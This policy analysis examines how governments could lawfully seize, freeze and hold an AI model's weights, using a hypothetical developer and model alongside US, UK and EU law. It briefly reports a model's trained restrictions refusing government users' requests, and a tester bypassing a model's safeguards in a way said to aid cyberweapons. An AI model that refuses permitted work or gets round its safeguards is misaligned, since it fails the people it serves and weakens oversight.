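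The designation rested on two procurement statutes with different routes to court, which is why two courts have reached opposite results. One lets the secretary keep risky suppliers out of sensitive military systems, and Judge Lin heard the challenge to its use in San Francisco. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the appeal, shows that the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supply during an active conflict.

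On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and broken the procurement statute. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The 2–1 majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation, and that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Henderson's dissent, which denied that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect.

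On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

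Neither court had to decide whether the government could take a model, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, but the evidence is relevant to seizure. On the undisputed facts before Judge Lin, once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the deployed model. It also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon could already use working copies of the model and was fighting for permission to use them as it liked.

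The D.C. Circuit was also concerned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had, more than once, stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin was less troubled, noting that in the incident the government's lawyers cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Both accounts can be true. A government that holds the weights is free from the developer's interference, but it gets the model as the developer trained it. To change how the model behaves, officials would have to fine-tune it or make the developer do so. A company ordered under Title I to retrain a model could object that it does not supply that product.

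### Export controls and the order of 12 June

Export law applies to weights more naturally than most of these statutes do. The Commerce Department regulates exports of "technology" as well as goods. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A Biden administration rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The department can still require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation.

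Anthropic received an order from the department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026. Anthropic says the order required it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

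The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

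The legal basis was plausible but open to challenge, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. An order confined to the weights would have been easier to defend legally, but it would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, and some of those employees might have been the people best able to fix the fault. The department could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers.

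Commerce later lifted the order. The government had used it to shut down two leading models within hours, without entering a building or locating any files. This worked only because Anthropic cooperated. The company kept the weights, and officials gained no new ability to test the models or check what happened to the copies.

A licence requirement could stop Northmere from sending new checkpoints to Ireland or giving foreign engineers access to the weights, but it would not bring back the copy already in Ireland. Export law also includes a narrow power of seizure. Officers with probable cause to believe that someone is exporting articles illegally can seize and detain them. They could therefore stop a courier carrying Tern on a drive through an airport, but they could not use this power to collect the original from Ohio. Northmere could challenge a licensing order in a federal district court.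 However, Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on reviewing agencies, so the company would have to show that officials had violated the Constitution or gone beyond what the statute allows.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The owner of blocked property still owns it but cannot use or transfer it without a licence, so blocking model weights would have the same effect as a freeze order.

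Northmere is an American company, and a danger that arose in its own training runs is not obviously a foreign threat. The Irish subsidiary gives the government some basis for using the Act, because its copy is foreign-owned and Treasury regulations generally define "interest" broadly. The Act would fit much better if a front company for a hostile state stored a stolen copy of Tern in an American data centre. The president can confiscate property outright only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that took part.

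Congress also barred the president from using the Act to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format. Two federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that model weights are information because they are a file of numbers that anyone can send over the internet. The government would answer that weights work more like a machine than a film or a newspaper, and that the exception does not cover some exports controlled for national security. No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights. Because it concerns cross-border trade, it would help a developer less if the developer's copies had never left the country.

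The Supreme Court made broad readings of the Act riskier in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. By six votes to three, it rejected the administration's argument that the president's power under the Act to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. The case did not involve AI, but an official who wanted to take an American developer's weights would have to argue similarly that a general power to regulate or prohibit the holding of property includes a power to take it. That argument is hard to win because Congress dealt with confiscation in a separate clause and limited it to hostilities and attacks.

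### Communications equipment, patents and compulsory purchase

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president, after proclaiming a war, threat of war or national emergency, to close radio stations and certain devices, remove their equipment or let a government department use them. Bullock and colleagues note that "devices" might include computers and servers, but think the government unlikely to use the power for this. The wording supports their doubt, because it covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which does not describe servers. The next subsection covers facilities for wire communication, which are closer to data centres, but it requires a state or threat of war. Under either subsection, the government would be taking control of equipment, and Northmere would still have its other copies.

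Invention secrecy orders are even further from a seizure, because they leave the inventor in possession. The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Northmere could receive an order about a new training method only if it had applied for a patent, and the application would not normally contain a trillion weights. AI developers can usually avoid these orders by treating their methods as trade secrets.

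Eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent, would give the government ownership. The Constitution presupposes the power and requires payment, but an agency needs authority from Congress to use it. The general federal statutes cover land. They let the government file a case in federal district court, deposit its estimate of the price and take title immediately. The court sets the final sum later. An agency with authority to buy land for the purpose could acquire the Ohio data centre this way, but it would need another statute to acquire the weights.

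A state might have wider powers. California's Supreme Court held in 1982 that a city could in principle use eminent domain to take intangible property such as the Oakland Raiders football franchise. Oakland eventually lost because a forced purchase would have interfered too much with interstate commerce. A state that tried to force the sale of an AI model used nationwide would face the same objection.

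### Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 expressly allows British ministers to make emergency regulations for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. That wording does not exclude computer files. If Northmere had a fourth copy of Tern in a data centre near London, regulations could authorise officials to take or delete it, but they could not apply to the copies in Ohio, Oregon or Ireland.

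An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Serious disruption of the energy supply can count as damage to human welfare, so an AI attack on the power grid could qualify. But the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must also be needed urgently, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The leaked page about Tern would be weak evidence, since it suggests that an attack is possible but not that one is about to happen.

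Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any event, although ministers can make new ones. No judge has to approve a confiscation beforehand, but a court can strike down the regulations, for example if they are disproportionate or breach human rights. The time limits have a serious gap for property, because the Act preserves whatever officials did while the regulations were in force. If officials deleted the London copy on the second day and Parliament rejected the regulations on the seventh, the vote would not restore the copy.

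### The European Union

The EU's powers are closer to product safety law than to emergency law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). It can also evaluate the model, and can request access for this through the developer's ordinary programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording does not mention weights, but the Commission could argue that access to them is an appropriate technical means, particularly if a developer's filters made testing through the interface unreliable. Access for an evaluation would still not give the Commission the right to take the weights file away.

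If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. In Northmere's case, any returned copies would go to Northmere rather than to the government.

The Commission enforces these powers mainly with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million. Companies can challenge the fines in the EU's courts. The fines give the Commission considerable influence over an American developer that wants European customers, but much less over one that is willing to leave the European market and keep its model.

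### Property under the European Convention

Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and all EU member states, and protects the possessions of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving an owner of property and controlling how the owner uses it. Both must have a basis in law and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. Compensation matters more for deprivation, where taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is usually disproportionate. EU institutions must respect a similar right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

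A Commission order to withdraw Tern from the market would be control of use. Permanent confiscation by a British minister would probably be deprivation, and the words "without compensation" in the Civil Contingencies Act would not protect the minister from a human rights claim. Temporary custody is harder to classify. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), British police had seized copies of a book for schoolchildren under obscenity law, and the European Court treated the provisional seizure as control of use because the publisher had lost them only temporarily. It also accepted their later destruction, but by then an English court had found the book obscene. A minister who had Tern deleted under emergency regulations would have no such judgment to rely on, unless the regulations required one first.

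## Taking and holding the weights: how custody would work

Whichever law officials relied on, the practical work of taking a model into custody would be much the same. They would have to find every copy, lock them all at nearly the same time, and later prove that the file they held was the one they had taken. Suppose a court has approved custody of Tern and officers are about to enter Northmere's data centre in Ohio.

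### Finding, freezing and removing the weights

Northmere stores three full copies of Tern, but many more exist while the service is running, because servers need the weights in memory to answer customers. Two terabytes of weights need at least eleven AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. One running copy would usually occupy two eight-chip servers, and a busy service might have hundreds of running copies. Switching the servers off clears their memory but not their disks, which often hold another copy for quick restarts. To be reasonably sure of finding everything, officials would need Northmere's storage records, backup schedules and transfer logs, but asking for those in advance would almost certainly warn the company.

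The freeze therefore has to come before most of the search. Any of the thirty engineers with keys could send Tern elsewhere in about 27 minutes, so the officers would first have Northmere's administrators and the cloud company cancel the keys and block large outgoing transfers at all three sites. If the court had ordered full custody, customers would then lose the service. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the two models withdrawn in June were unavailable for 18 days. Officials in that case did not have to search for copies or take anything away, so an outage caused by a seizure could easily last longer.

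Next, the officers record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file by a standard formula. A common formula, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 digits and letters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to create two files with the same code. If Northmere and the officers both sign a record of the code on the day, either side can recalculate it a year later to check that nobody has altered Tern. The calculation requires reading the whole file, which takes about 17 minutes for two terabytes at two gigabytes a second.

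Officers can also use the hash to search other servers for Tern, but they will find only exact copies. A compressed, fine-tuned or encrypted version has a different hash, and so does each piece of a split file. To find those, officers would have to look for unusually large files and compare samples of the numbers inside them.

The officers then copy the weights to encrypted drives and check that the copy has the right hash. Until it does, they should not alter the original, which may be the only good copy. Afterwards they can lock or delete what remains on Northmere's machines. Locking makes more sense before a court has heard Northmere, because the court can undo it.

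From then on, a log should show who opened the file, when, for what purpose, and how much data left the machine. Each entry can include the previous entry's hash, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to change all the later ones too. A court that kept its own copy of the latest hash would notice.

### How much there is to take

The weights are the smallest part of the material. The table's figures are based on an assumed 17 trillion tokens of training text for Tern, at about four bytes per token, and 100 checkpoints that Northmere kept and could resume training from. Each checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, compared with two for the weights alone, because it also includes a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that the training program uses to calculate how far to adjust that weight.

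| Material | Size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| Training data | 68 terabytes | 15 hours |
| 100 full checkpoints | 1,400 terabytes | 13 days |

Images and video would make the training data much larger. Officers could leave with the weights on the first morning, but copying everything else stored in Oregon would take about two weeks over that connection. They would probably do better to hash and seal the checkpoints where they are and take only a few, such as the last one and those from around the date of the leaked test.

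### Four ways to hold a model

Somebody then has to keep the drives. Each of the four main arrangements guards against some people and relies on others.

| Form of custody | Who could misuse the model | How it could leak or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Government storage | The agency, or another agency that gets the file from it | Spies or staff steal it, perhaps along with other companies' models |
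| Neutral keeper appointed by a court | The keeper's staff, especially if the keeper has its own AI business | The keeper's security is weaker than the developer's |
| Sealed storage at the developer's site | The developer, if it breaks the seal or has a hidden copy | The thieves who threatened the developer before can still try |
| Encrypted weights with a split key | Any group with enough parts of the key | Too many parts go missing and nobody can open the file |

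Government storage is the quickest arrangement if officials need to test the model, but Northmere would have to trust the agency that accused it. A neutral keeper would have less reason to misuse Tern, but few organisations can protect such a file. The large cloud companies could, but several sell their own models or own shares in AI developers. The national laboratories with the best security mostly belong to the government, through the Department of Energy.

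Sealed storage avoids moving the weights. International nuclear inspectors do something similar when they put seals and cameras on material that stays in the operator's plant. But weights, unlike fuel rods, can be copied, so inspectors cannot tell from an unbroken seal on one drive whether there are copies on others. The AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves the weights with the company, would rely on the developer even more heavily.

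Splitting the key is the least familiar arrangement. The usual method, secret sharing, can divide a key among the agency, the court and Northmere so that any two of them can open the file together but none can alone. A straight line gives a simplified example. Suppose the key is 7, and the line y = 7 + 3x passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Each party gets one point. Any two parties can draw the line and find the key, which is the value of y when x is 0. A party with only one point could draw a line through it in any direction, so the key could be any number. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

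Encrypted drives in a neutral keeper's vault, with the key split three ways, would probably be safer than any one of the other arrangements alone. If any two parts of the key were enough to decrypt the weights, Northmere could not block a test that both the agency and the court wanted, and losing one part would not make the weights unreadable. The protection ends when someone decrypts the file, because the test machines then hold readable weights that the agency could keep. Nor does the arrangement protect any unencrypted copy made before the seizure.

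### The trade secret seizure procedure

The U.S. Congress's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* already sets out a detailed procedure for seizing valuable files, but only for private disputes. Northmere could use it against an engineer who left with Tern's weights on a drive, but the government could not use it against Northmere, which owns the weights. The procedure is still the closest template for a new law.

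A company applies to a federal court without telling the other side. The judge can order a seizure only in "extraordinary circumstances", and only if specific facts clearly show all of the following:

1. An ordinary court order would not work, because the target would evade or disobey it.
2. Without a seizure, the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury.
3. That injury outweighs the harm to the target's legitimate interests, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties.
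4. The applicant is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the target obtained or used it by improper means, or conspired to.
5. The target actually possesses the secret and the property to be seized.
6. The application describes the property with reasonable particularity and, as far as is reasonable, its location.
7. The target would destroy, move or hide the material if warned.
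8. The applicant has not publicised the request.

A law on dangerous models would replace the proof of theft with proof of danger or of a broken rule, and could keep most of the other requirements. The need to show that an ordinary order would fail would protect Northmere best. Westlaw Journal Intellectual Property (2020) describes a case in which a man sent his employer's confidential documents to his own email account, tried to cover it up and refused to return a laptop and phone. The judge still refused a seizure and told him to bring the devices to court, unaltered. In another case, the owner of a restaurant business won an ordinary order against a former employee, who certified that she had obeyed it. About 18 months later the owner learned that she had kept the secrets, and the court granted a seizure. A law on AI could likewise start with a freeze order and move to custody if the developer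 broke it.

The order must cover as little property as possible and set a hearing within seven days, unless the target and anyone else harmed agree to another date. At the hearing, the applicant must prove its case again, this time with the target present. If the applicant fails, the court must cancel or change the order. A federal officer, usually a marshal, carries out the seizure. The applicant may not take part, but the court can send an independent technical expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

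The court takes custody of the material and must protect it from physical and electronic access. Until the hearing, storage devices must stay off every network unless both sides consent, and neither side may see or copy the material. Anyone with an interest in it can ask the court to have it encrypted. The court can also appoint a special master, a neutral person who separates the stolen secrets from everything else and helps return the rest.

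Courts rarely have a secure vault for computer equipment. Lau (2017), in *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices*, a guide for judges from the federal courts' research agency, suggests appointing a "substitute custodian" to hold the material for the court. Lau's model order requires the custodian to keep electronic devices in Faraday enclosures, which block radio signals, and to give the court an inventory before the hearing. The custodian may not search or copy anything without permission. The Act does not mention such custodians. In *Compaq v. Hardware 4 Less* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found no authority to appoint one under similar wording in trademark law and had the goods turned over to the court's clerk. A law on AI models should therefore expressly allow courts to appoint a custodian.

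It should also deal differently with copying. Lau thinks that the ban on copies may force officers to take whole devices, because they cannot copy a disk and leave the original behind. Judges have still ordered copying in several cases. Under a strict ban, officers would have to remove Tern's servers even though one checked copy on a drive would be enough. Whether copying is itself a seizure under the Constitution is a separate question. Lau also prefers experts to finish their work on site within eight hours, which is realistic for Tern's weights but not for 1,400 terabytes of checkpoints.

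A person harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the applicant for losses such as lost profits and damage to reputation, and for punitive damages if the applicant acted in bad faith. The applicant must post security in advance, which has ranged from $1,000, where officers only copied and deleted files, to $250,000, where they took phones and computers. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose $250,000 in revenue in under five hours if it could not use the model. Federal agencies do not normally post security when they ask for an injunction, so a new law would need another way to fund compensation for wrongful seizures.

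### How often courts have ordered it

Judges have rarely used the procedure. In *How 5-Year-Old Defend Trade Secrets Act Has Met Its Goals*, Klapow, Kornweiss and Logan (2021) counted just over 20 requests from 2016 to May 2021, of which courts granted about half. Companies filed more than 3,300 cases under the Act by the end of 2019 alone, so fewer than one case in 150 involved a request. Over the same five years, courts granted 510 of 713 requests for ordinary temporary restraining orders, or about 72 per cent.

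Ex parte seizures still seem to be rare. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026) puts the total at more than 9,500 DTSA cases in ten years, and Mitchell (2026), in *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value of Ex Parte Seizure Filings*, calls the remedy "sparingly sought and rarely granted". Even if the number of requests had tripled since 2021, they would make up less than 1 per cent of all cases.

The procedure is also slow for an emergency. Among the cases that Westlaw Journal Intellectual Property reviewed, one order took three weeks and several took five to seven days. The fastest took one day, and the judge later lifted the restrictions after hearing the defendant. The delay is somewhat less risky because the target does not know about the application while the judge considers it, but anyone at Northmere who guessed what was coming would have plenty of time to copy Tern.

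Goldman argues in *The DTSA Ex Parte Seizure Provision Was Always Bad Policy* that Congress should have left the seizure procedure out of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because it could never catch the fleeing thief Congress had in mind and because judges routinely make mistakes when they hear only one side. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that an applicant cannot appeal a judge's refusal to order a seizure. That rule does limited damage in a commercial dispute, where money can usually make up for some of the loss, but Congress might want to allow a fast appeal if a refusal would leave a dangerous model in use.

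### Shared servers and personal data

The trade secret procedure would not cover the Oregon copy of Tern. The target must have "actual possession" of the property, meaning direct physical control, and Lau quotes a Senate report saying that a server operator's machines and the data on them do not meet that test. Congress wanted to protect third parties, but a law that copied this rule would let any developer avoid seizure of its weights by keeping them on a rented server.

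Ordering the cloud company to do the work would be better. In trade secret cases, courts have ordered Microsoft, Dropbox and Google to copy and preserve data linked to a defendant's accounts and to report past activity on them. The cloud company in Oregon could similarly lock Northmere's storage and hand over a copy of the weights, leaving other customers' data alone. If Northmere had encrypted the files with its own keys, the copy would still be good enough for a freeze, but no one could read or test it without Northmere's help.

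The training data may include names, addresses, medical stories from web forums and conversations that users had with earlier models. Under the 2016 Act, the court must keep unrelated material confidential, and a special master can set it aside. The examiners would have to use automated searches, because 17 trillion tokens are too many to read. They could leave the data sealed in Oregon and run only court-approved searches, such as a search for manuals on power-grid software.

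Taking only the weights does not completely avoid the problem, because models sometimes memorise and repeat passages of their training data. European data protection regulators concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the Irish subsidiary might need a basis in EU data protection law before sending even the weights to an American agency.

### Copies abroad and published weights

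American courts have read the trade secret law as applying to conduct abroad if some act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit called the law's reach "global" in a case against DMARC Advisor BV, which had gained access to secrets on American servers and used them in competing software. But the law does not let American marshals enter a building in Ireland.

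The court could instead order Northmere's managers in Ohio to lock the Irish copy remotely, which might take minutes, and could fine the company for contempt if they refused. Officials would still need help from the Irish authorities to check that nobody in Ireland had kept another copy, and formal requests for legal assistance often take months. If an unrelated foreign company held the file, pressure on Northmere would achieve very little.

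Taking custody of the developer's copy achieves little once the weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Officials might still want the unpublished checkpoints and logs as evidence.

Other companies' open models also limit what custody of a closed model can achieve. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If Tern were one of the best closed models and the gap stayed the same, locking it up would keep its hacking ability from the public for roughly half a year. That could be long enough to fix the most exposed power grids, but a one-year seizure might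 well outlast its purpose.

### Engineers who could build it again

The engineers' know-how would be hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some techniques can be passed on in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen. A court could order Northmere not to train a replacement and order its staff not to reveal trade secrets.

The 2016 Act, though, does not let a court stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions the court sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. A competitor that hired thirty of a developer's engineers could probably build a similar model sooner than a competitor starting from nothing, but a law that kept those engineers from working elsewhere in AI would be much harsher than seizing a file.

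### Whether the government's store would be safer

If a government held the weights of several leading models, every capable foreign intelligence service would want them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes this case against Senator Blackburn's draft bill, which would require developers to give the Department of Energy their weights on request. The think tank counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian intelligence got into the business networks of the department and of the agency that manages the nuclear stockpile. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

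These breaches are good evidence about the security of ordinary office networks, but weaker evidence about drives kept off them. The theft of the National Security Agency's hacking tools is a more worrying precedent. A group called the Shadow Brokers published many of them in 2016 and 2017, and attackers soon used one in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The agency specialised in this kind of security and still lost dangerous files. The argument applies most strongly to a programme that collects every developer's weights, since a rarely used seizure power would put only one or two models in the store.

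The usual reply is that the developers' own security is not good enough either. RAND divides the protection of weights into five security levels (SL), according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.
- **SL4:** standard operations by leading state cyber agencies.
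- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

To reach a higher level on this scale, a developer has to keep its copies on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, screen for disloyal staff and protect the weights even while the model is running. The highest levels also require isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. If Northmere's outgoing connection carried only 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 44 hours to send Tern out, instead of 27 minutes. It is doubtful that Northmere meets even SL3, because it has thirty keyholders and a rented site in Oregon.

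Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. One person's guess is weak evidence, but other evidence also suggests that SL5 is some way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, appeared only in May 2026. An earlier essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, described Anthropic as the only developer that aimed to protect its weights against states, and expressed doubt that it would manage this in time. Anthropic has since rewritten the relevant policy. Outsiders also find it hard to check developers' security. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five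 leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

If both sides' security is doubtful, an agency that takes a model to protect it from theft ought to show that its own storage meets a higher security level than the developer's. Otherwise, moving the model only adds the risk of transport. Helping the developer improve its security might be safer. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must treat the developers' security as a national security responsibility. But neither approach would help if officials feared the developer itself.

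### What the keeper may do with the model

Under the trade secret template, nobody could run Tern while it was in custody. Lau's model agreement also forbids the technical expert from using or testing the secret except to help carry out the seizure. Those rules suit a stolen recipe, which the court only has to keep safe. A regulator who took Tern because of a page about power grids would need to test it, so a new law would have to allow limited testing.

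A sensible rule would allow only tests that bear on the reason for the seizure, under a plan the court has approved. The examiners would work on isolated machines and use a second copy, so the original and its hash stay unchanged. An expert for Northmere could watch, since the company disputes how the leaked test was set up. If the examiners fine-tuned Tern to draw out hidden abilities, they would probably produce a version more dangerous than the seized one, so the plan should specify when they must delete it.

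The law should also forbid the agency to use Tern. Officials who hold a powerful hacking model will be tempted to use it against foreign networks or lend it to the military. Existing law makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but it is aimed at disclosure rather than use inside an agency. The ban would also have to cover Tern's outputs, because with enough of them the agency could train an imitation by distillation, return the original with its hash intact and keep most of what it wanted. Testing Tern's attacks on a replica grid might produce millions of tokens, while training a good imitation would probably require billions, so a log of Tern's outputs would help to expose distillation.

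Northmere could not enforce these limits by itself, just as Anthropic could not with Claude at the Pentagon, because it would not see what officials asked Tern to do. The log should therefore go to the court as well as the agency. If the key were split three ways and the examiners had to wipe their machines after each test, the agency would have to persuade either the court or Northmere before opening the file again.

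## Court approval: before or after the seizure, and how soon

Rules on testing and logging would do little for Northmere unless a judge could enforce them. A judge also has to decide whether officials should have the model at all. A seizure law must specify whether the judge must decide this before officers lock the files or afterwards and, if afterwards, how soon. The Constitution sets a minimum, and existing statutes on failing banks, foreign spies and seized cars go beyond it in different ways.

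### The rule and its exception

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Due process ordinarily requires the government to give the owner notice and a chance to respond before it acts. Courts make an exception when waiting would defeat the purpose of the government's action. In 1908, the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let health inspectors destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could challenge them in court afterward.

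Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call due process concerns negligible for a scheme that licenses AI models, though they advise regulators to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that is refused a license to release a model doesn't lose anything it already had. If officials seized Tern, they would be taking a product Northmere already sells, so Northmere would have a much stronger due process claim.

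### Weighing the interests: Mathews v. Eldridge

The usual test for how much process the government owes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge was a worker who received disability benefits until 1972, when officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. He could reply in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later, but the payments stopped in between. The Court upheld this by six votes to two. It told judges to consider three factors:

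1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

To weigh the private interest, the Court asked how badly the wait would hurt someone who eventually won. Eldridge would have received all his missed payments if he had won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a full hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family might have nothing to live on in the meantime. Northmere's position is between the two. If it earns $500 million a year from Tern, each day offline costs it about $1.4 million, which the government could repay. Money is a poorer remedy if customers move to a competitor for good, or if the weights leak from the government's store.

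The risk of a mistake is high in Northmere's case. The Court thought written answers were enough for Eldridge because disability decisions mostly rest on routine medical reports. Here, the regulator has one page from one departing engineer, and the two sides disagree about what the test measured. Northmere could clear up much of this by producing the full test log, which should show which checkpoint was tested and might reveal a faulty set-up. A judge who heard only the regulator would probably not see the log.

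In Eldridge's case, the government's interest was largely in saving money, since about 3.7 million people received benefits under the programme and a full hearing before every cut-off would have been expensive. A law on seizing models might produce one or two cases a year, so the cost of hearings would hardly matter. The government's main interests would be preventing an attack on a power grid and keeping Northmere from hearing about the seizure in time to send a copy elsewhere.

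The first two factors therefore favour hearing Northmere before the seizure, while the third favours surprise. But officials need surprise only until they have locked the files. A court could let them lock every known copy without warning, then hear Northmere before anyone removed or tested the weights. Northmere would lose some revenue in the meantime but would get most of the benefit of an early hearing. It could use the delay to move any hidden copy, but it could also do that if officials took the known copies into custody.

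### Yachts, houses and cars

The Supreme Court has considered surprise seizures mainly in civil forfeiture cases, in which the government sues for ownership of property linked to a crime without having to convict the owner. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), officials in Puerto Rico had found marijuana on a leased yacht and seized the yacht without first telling the company that owned it. The Court allowed this because someone could have moved, hidden or destroyed the yacht before a hearing.

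In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), a case about a house in Hawaii, the Supreme Court held that officials must ordinarily give notice and a hearing before they seize land or buildings, which "can be neither moved nor concealed". The Court added that the government could protect its interest in less drastic ways, such as a restraining order if the owner seemed likely to damage the house.

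Tern is easier to move than the yacht in *Calero-Toledo*, so that case is good authority for entering Northmere's data centres without warning. After the first hour, if officials have found all the copies, cancelled the keys and blocked the connections, Tern is about as hard to move as a house, and a freeze order serves the same purpose as the restraining order in *Good*.

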